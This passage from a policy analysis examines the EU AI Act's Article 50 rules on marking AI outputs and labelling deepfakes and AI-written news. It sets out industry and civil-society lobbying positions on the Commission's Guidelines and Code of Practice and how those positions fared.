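Article 50(2) contains no such exception. It applies to outputs regardless of who buys the system. Employees can be deceived too, and AFME's own *Consultation Response* (2025) supports this point by stressing the growing use of malicious deepfakes in cyberattacks.

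AFME asked more specifically about exemptions from marking where the user already knows enough, where a human has reviewed the text, and where AI only supports the work, for example by "providing drafts, even if sent to client". The law exempts deployers from labelling public-interest text that a human has reviewed, but it does not exempt providers from marking that text.

The European Commission created a narrow exemption for industrial and business applications, with three conditions that all have to be met:

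- The output is strictly technical, such as an engineering design or a maintenance instruction.
- Only a limited, predefined group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations is meant to see it.
- Nobody intends to share it outside the company, and safeguards prevent foreseeable misuse.

AFME's client draft fails the third condition and almost certainly the other two. A factory's internal maintenance instructions could meet all three. The Commission also excluded messages that only machines read and intermediate material in film, game and advertising production, although the finished work still needs a mark. Content generated live in a game or virtual reality may be exempt if nobody records it, marking is not feasible, and users know it is artificial.

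### Model makers, system providers and business customers

Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems. A model is the trained network that produces the words or pictures, and a system is the product built around it. Suppose one company licenses its model to a second, which sells a writing assistant under its own name to an insurer. The second company must mark the output. The model maker has no marking duty for that product, and neither does the insurer if it uses the assistant as supplied. The insurer becomes a provider too if it retrains the assistant and puts it into service under its own name, or if it develops a chatbot in-house for its own staff.

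The company required to mark an output may find it hard to do so. It can add metadata to a finished image, but a text watermark of the kind described earlier has to influence which words the model chooses as it writes. The *Joint Industry Statement* made this point on behalf of companies that build on third-party models and have no access to the generation process.

The first draft of the Code required model makers to mark content, and the second draft made this voluntary. In its response to the second draft, which was filed in the German lobby register, Google asked for the voluntary provisions to be removed as well. It argued that Article 50(2) does not cover models, that marking at model level is less robust and lowers the quality of the output, and that the market would support such tools if they proved useful. BSA also asked for model-level obligations to be explicitly excluded.

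Google and BSA were right about the wording of the law. But BSA's two positions are hard to reconcile. It wanted model makers to be free of any obligation, then joined a statement that downstream companies cannot watermark text without access that model makers control. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft as well as many companies that build on other firms' models, which may explain why it took both positions.

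The European Commission left the duty to mark outputs with the system provider, who may rely on a mark added by the model maker or a specialist but remains responsible for the result. Model makers and those who release open-source models and components are only encouraged to help, though a complete open-source system has to comply. Google obtained one change to the second draft, which had let signatories rely on outside marking tools only if the supplier followed the Code. The final version has no such condition.

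AFME had asked for objective criteria for judging feasibility because providers' resources vary. The European Commission replied that feasibility does not depend on an individual provider's resources, but that it must be judged within the "specific technical architecture" concerned. A small firm therefore cannot use a lack of engineers as an excuse. It might still argue that it has no access to the model's generation process, and the Guidelines do not settle whether that would excuse it.

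### What BSA won and what it still opposed

In October 2025, BSA (2025) asked mainly for clear definitions, including one of "synthetic text", and for flexible marking methods. By April 2026 its list of requests was much longer. It welcomed the improvements since the first draft of the Code but still objected to much of Section 1. Its requests, other than the exclusions for code and business use, had the following outcomes.

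| BSA's request | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents should disclose themselves but not mark their output | April 2026 | Refused for text, images, audio and video that people will perceive |
| Logging should be enough for internal systems | April 2026 | Refused, unless the system is exempt from marking altogether |
| Detection tools should be voluntary | April 2026 | Refused, because a mark that nobody can detect does not comply |
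| Marks need not survive substantial human editing | April 2026 | No general exception |
| One marking technique should be enough for lower-risk output | July 2026 | Accepted for free-form text and closed products such as car navigation |

BSA's examples of human editing included doctors reviewing AI-generated image masks when planning radiotherapy. Those masks may not need marks even without human editing, because the European Commission exempted technical processing of medical images, including contours and annotations, within medical devices.

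The *Joint Industry Statement* came out on 3 July, after the final Code but before the final Guidelines. The associations now cited the Code in support of some requests, such as allowing a single technique for lower-risk outputs. Their larger objection was that the draft Guidelines encouraged regulators to use the Code as a general benchmark, which would make a voluntary document binding in practice. The final Guidelines let a provider use a single technique if it meets all four legal criteria, so companies that haven't signed the Code have some freedom.

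The associations also asked for enough time to comply. The grace period for older systems, which ended on 2 December 2026, comes from the AI Omnibus. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* describes the Omnibus as formally adopted. Providers that miss the deadline risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

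## When deepfakes and news texts need a visible label

Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell audiences when content is a deepfake and, in some cases, when text is AI-written. The European Commission requires a notice that people can see or hear without special tools, so a broadcaster still has to label a deepfake even if its watermark works perfectly.

Few broadcasters, publishers, picture agencies or film bodies appear to have published their answers from autumn 2025, so the best record of the media's views is the objections to the draft Guidelines in June 2026.

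### Deciding whether something is a deepfake

A deployer can work through four questions:

1. Is the use professional? People who make deepfakes for purely personal purposes have no labelling duty.
2. Does the image, audio or video closely resemble an existing person, object, place, animal or event?
3. Would it falsely appear authentic or truthful to someone likely to encounter it?
4. If it is a deepfake, does it belong to an evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar work? If so, a lighter notice is enough.

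Suppose a production company makes a documentary about a dead politician and uses AI to recreate her voice reading her own letters. The company is the deployer, even if a freelance sound editor runs the software. The recording resembles a real person, and viewers could mistake it for an archive tape. The European Commission distinguishes authenticity (whether content has the origin it seems to have) from truthfulness (whether what it conveys is correct). The recording is probably a deepfake because the voice is not authentic, even though the letters are genuine. The company did not mean to deceive anyone, but that does not affect the classification.

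The company might argue that its documentary is a creative work. The Commission accepts that some documentaries are, but says that a deepfake that is both informative and creative counts as informative. The documentary would therefore need an ordinary label, while a feature film using the same voice could have a lighter notice.

### Does the subject have to exist?

By law, a deepfake has to resemble something "existing". The German Bar Association was unsure whether this included the invented faces on the website This Person Does Not Exist. Homo Digitalis saw a loophole, because a video of a fictional official announcing a policy, or a photograph of a disaster that never happened, can deceive people as effectively as an imitation of something real. It wanted the definition to cover any realistic content that a reasonably attentive audience would probably believe.

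Video Games Europe (2026), the games industry's association, objected when the draft Guidelines took a similar position. It said that including things that "can exist or could have existed" went well beyond the wording of the law. The EBU and private broadcasters, writing jointly to the Commission, also wanted a narrower definition, limited to content with a real risk of deception.

The final Guidelines cover anything that exists or that "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". The European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) calls the inclusion of plausible subjects an expansion. But the draft wording quoted by Video Games Europe was already at least as broad, and the word "plausibly" may narrow it slightly.

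Homo Digitalis argues more convincingly from the law's purpose, but the games industry has the better argument about its wording, because if every realistic subject counts as existing, the word "existing" excludes little beyond fantastical subjects such as dragons, or elephants driving cars. The difference may matter less for news than either side suggests, because a fabricated flood is usually set in a real, recognisable town. It matters more for advertising, where the human models may be invented.

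In BILETA's response, Griffin listed borderline cases for the Commission to classify. The final Guidelines suggest the following answers, though the details of each case could change them.

| Borderline case | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Photographs of invented people, such as Levi's virtual models | Deepfake if viewers could take them for real people |
| Virtual influencer who imitates nobody | Ordinary label if realistic and focused only on showing off a sponsored product |
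| Celebrity voice cloned for satire | Lighter notice if the satire is evident |
| Photo retouched with generative fill | No label for minor changes, label if the edit misleads viewers about what the photo shows |
| Film actor made to look younger | Lighter notice |
| AI music in the style of an existing artist | Lighter notice |

### Whose perception counts

Content counts as a deepfake only if it would "falsely appear to a person" to be authentic or truthful, but the law does not specify which person. The German Bar Association asked whether the "reasonably well-informed" person from the chatbot rules could be the standard. Video Games Europe also wanted the same standard for both, arguing that a player who knows that a computer controls a character will also know that the footballer on the screen is not real.

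The European Commission refused. Deployers must consider everyone they can reasonably foresee seeing the content, including children, elderly people and others who know little about AI, and it may be enough that the content would mislead these groups. This follows the law's wording, because the "reasonably well-informed" standard appears only in Article 50(1). For "existing", the Commission relied on the law's purpose instead, but both interpretations mean that more content needs a label.

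Under the Guidelines, deployers need not anticipate every way others might spread content beyond its intended audience. An AI-generated prairie behind real actors in a film needs no label, because the audience does not expect it to be authentic. Advertisers can place a real car against an artificial background, but making the car look better than it is may turn the picture into a deepfake. The standard is stricter for news photographs, because substantial changes to the background, beyond standard editorial practice, may affect whether people believe them.

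### Satire, films and games

The lighter rule for art applies only when a work's artistic or satirical nature is evident. It covers an AI-altered picture that places a politician in a scene clearly mocking a policy. It does not cover a realistic picture of celebrities doing something they never did, unless the picture has a fictional, satirical or similar purpose.

The German Bar Association pointed out that the notice for a creative work must not hamper enjoyment of the work, but Article 50(5) still requires a clear notice no later than first exposure. Satire often depends on the audience briefly believing what it sees, and an early label can spoil that. The European Commission confirmed that Article 50(5) applies to creative works too. Filmmakers therefore have some choice about the form of the notice but little about its timing, and a notice that appears only in the closing credits would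 probably come too late.

Some evidence suggests that labels harm satire less than the lawyers feared. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2025), in *Written input for the AI Office Working Group 2*, cite research in which labels on AI-generated video parodies, particularly political satire, helped viewers understand the joke and enjoy it more. This weakens the case for hiding the notice, though labels may still spoil some jokes.

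WITNESS argued that creative works should not be exempt from disclosure. An obvious joke on a comedy programme may not look like one after somebody cuts it into a short clip and shares it in a messaging app. WITNESS suggested that machine-readable layers could keep the information attached to the work with little change to what people see or hear. Those layers can help platforms and investigators but do not replace the disclosure notice.

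Microsoft wanted games left out altogether, arguing in its *Key recommendations for the forthcoming EC Guidelines on Article 50 AI Act* that publishing a game is different from deploying an AI system and that not every game uses AI. This is a good argument for a publisher that only distributes another studio's work, but it does not help a studio that uses AI to recreate a real athlete. Video Games Europe argued instead that games do not deceive anyone, and gave the example of a real circuit in a racing game.

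The final Guidelines give the games industry part of what it wanted. Invented forests and castles in games are not deepfakes, and neither are cloned voices for fictional characters if nobody is deceived about who is speaking. But gaming imagery containing deepfakes of real people is still subject to the lighter labelling rule instead of being exempt. This is hard to reconcile with the Guidelines' test of audience expectations, since a player would rarely mistake a simulated footballer for footage of a match.

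Video Games Europe also suggested putting any necessary notice in places such as the terms of service, credits, settings, manual or store page. The Commission rules out notices that appear only in a manual, in terms that people rarely read or under layers of menus. A prominent notice on the store page or opening screen is more likely to comply.

### When a news text needs a label

A deployer must label a text that is published to inform the public on a matter of public interest, unless the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

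Suppose a local newspaper uses AI to draft a report on the town council's decision to close a swimming pool. The report counts as published even behind a paywall, a case the German Bar Association had asked about. It also meets the public-interest condition because it informs readers about local politics. However, it needs no label, because an editor compares the draft with the council's minutes, corrects a figure and approves it, and the newspaper's website names the publisher responsible and gives contact details.

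The newspaper can lose the exception if someone asks an AI system to rewrite the report after the editor has approved it, because the European Commission treats the result as AI-generated text that needs a new review. The exception covers only text, so a realistic AI picture of the councillors arguing, or an audio version of the report in a regular presenter's cloned voice, would need a label even if the editor had approved it.

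The German Bar Association doubted that anyone could define where public interest begins. It asked whether the term covers a magazine feature on a politician's home life, or football matches ranging from amateur games to international tournaments. Homo Digitalis was more concerned that the definition would be too narrow. It wanted the Commission to follow European case law, include subjects such as public health and corporate wrongdoing, and consider whether a text was likely to influence public opinion or civic decisions.

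The Commission adopted a broad list of subjects but did not require a text to be likely to influence readers. The list includes economic, scientific and cultural developments that may be the subject of public debate. It covers more than newspapers, including a listed company's reports for investors and a weather service's storm warning. Whether sports coverage counts remains partly open, since a routine match report is not obviously a matter for public debate. A chatbot's news summary is outside the rule if only the person who asked for it can see it. That distinction may be hard to apply to news apps that write a different version for every reader.

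### Whether human review is enough

The German Bar Association said that checking spelling and grammar should not count as review, because the reviewer has to prevent misinformation. The European Commission agreed. Reviewers need relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts, and an editor must have the power to reject the text. Approval by another AI system does not count, and neither does an editorial policy that nobody applies to the article.

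Griffin was more sceptical and wrote, in BILETA's response, that human review of AI content is not really meaningful because people normally lack the ability to assess it critically. This seems too sweeping. A local reporter can check a council vote against the minutes whether a colleague or a machine wrote the draft. The objection is stronger when one editor approves hundreds of articles a day, or when the text makes medical claims that the editor cannot judge. The Commission's requirement that reviewers have relevant knowledge addresses the lack of expertise better than the volume of articles.

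Helberger and colleagues objected to the exception itself. They cited research showing that news readers want to know whether AI wrote an article even if an editor controlled it. An editor's check can make an article more reliable, but readers still don't learn how the newspaper produced it. The exception makes sense if the law is meant to prevent deception about facts, but not if it is meant to let people choose how much machine-written news they read, because they would lack the information they need to choose.

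The same paper also contains evidence that an AI label on a headline makes readers more sceptical because they assume the whole process was automatic. A bare label on a carefully edited article could therefore mislead them too. Newspapers could avoid both problems by voluntarily adding a sentence explaining that AI wrote the draft and an editor checked the facts.

### Who has to label, and what platforms must do

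Microsoft wanted the labelling duty to stay with deployers. Its *Key recommendations for the forthcoming EC Guidelines on Article 50 AI Act* argues that a provider cannot know when it builds a system whether somebody will publish the resulting text to inform the public. This is convincing, because the same paragraph could end up in a private email or on a news site. The argument is somewhat less convincing for deepfakes, since a provider may notice that a user has asked for a video of a named politician, though it still cannot tell whether the video is a private joke or part of a campaign.

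WITNESS accepted that deployers have their own duty but wanted providers to build in visible labels as well. It argued that people are more likely to understand labels from a few large AI companies than from many different deployers. It also argued against relying on providers alone, because within days of the release of OpenAI's Sora, people used dedicated tools to strip the watermarks from its videos.

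The Guidelines keep the labelling duty with deployers. A social network that only hosts someone else's deepfake is not a deployer, and a person who posts one for purely personal reasons is exempt. Article 50(4) may therefore not require anyone to label some of the most widely shared deepfakes.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, fills part of this gap. It requires very large platforms and search engines to reduce the serious risks their services create, and Article 35 lists prominent labels on deceptive images, audio and video as one possible measure. According to the European Commission, this measure covers misleading content made with any tool, including ordinary editing software, and applies to the platform that spreads it. A deployer can also meet its own labelling duty on a platform by using that platform's labelling tool, as long as the label is clear.

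Under the DSA, a missing label is not always a reason to delete a post. The German Bar Association supported this, because a platform should first assess whether a deepfake is, for example, defamatory. Griffin saw a gap, since platforms must remove only illegal material and a deepfake would not be illegal just because it lacked a label. Microsoft thought deepfakes might qualify as "illegal content" in some cases and asked for clarification. Requiring platforms to add the missing label would address much of Griffin's concern without removing harmless videos.

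Kwarkye and colleagues noted that deepfakes in political campaigns can also fall under the EU's rules on political advertising, and suggested a standard disclosure that could satisfy several laws at once.

### What audiences do with labels

The broadcasters mainly argued that too many labels would make each one less useful. "If warning messages become ubiquitous, people will stop noticing them," said Sophia Wistehube, a lawyer at the EBU. They also wanted to avoid labels that stay on screen throughout a programme. The final Guidelines treat each person's first exposure separately, so a single notice at the start of a radio programme may not reach a listener who tunes in halfway.

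Helberger and colleagues report that people tend to overlook labels, which supports the broadcasters' concern that labels would be ignored. They also cite studies in which realistic synthetic video reduced trust in news generally, and more recent research suggesting that deepfake labels can make people less willing to share good-quality, authentic information. The research suggests a different problem from the one the broadcasters feared, which is that people who notice the labels may also become suspicious of genuine news.

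The design of the notice matters. Practical tips on spotting synthetic content helped people recognise it and did not appear to make them more sceptical of news media. In one experiment, then awaiting publication, a two-sentence disclosure produced the most trust and a five-sentence version produced less. Trust is an imperfect measure of success, though, because a good label should reduce trust in an unreliable article.

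In group interviews, Dutch audience members wanted to know what data the AI relied on and how it influenced their news. Some suggested distinguishing between work that is fully AI-generated, partly AI-assisted, or made with only a little AI. They also expected someone to enforce the rules. The paper covers most of this research in a sentence or two and gives no sample sizes, so it is more useful for identifying what might go wrong with labels than for estimating how often problems occur.

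### Mixed content and the common icon

WITNESS rejected a simple division between "made by AI" and "made by human", because people constantly combine and edit both kinds of material. It asked the Commission to clarify what counts as a deepfake and to address low-quality AI content and personalised video feeds. The first draft of the Code used a common set of categories and an icon to show different degrees of AI use. WITNESS thought that ordinary users would struggle to tell "AI-generated" from "AI-assisted", especially in translation. It preferred one simple icon that people could tap to see the content's "recipe".

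A short visible label with more detail available by tapping fits the research better than a long notice, and still lets the Dutch interviewees find the detail they asked for. An icon showing only "AI" would not resolve the division. The visible part also has to be clear without a tap, because the European Commission does not let deployers rely on people taking extra steps to discover that content is artificial.

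The final Code includes a common symbol, the EU AI Icon. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, the Code encourages platforms to offer the icon, or an equivalent, on the screen where users upload content. A company could then label an advertisement while uploading it. Private users, who have no duty to label their content, could do the same.
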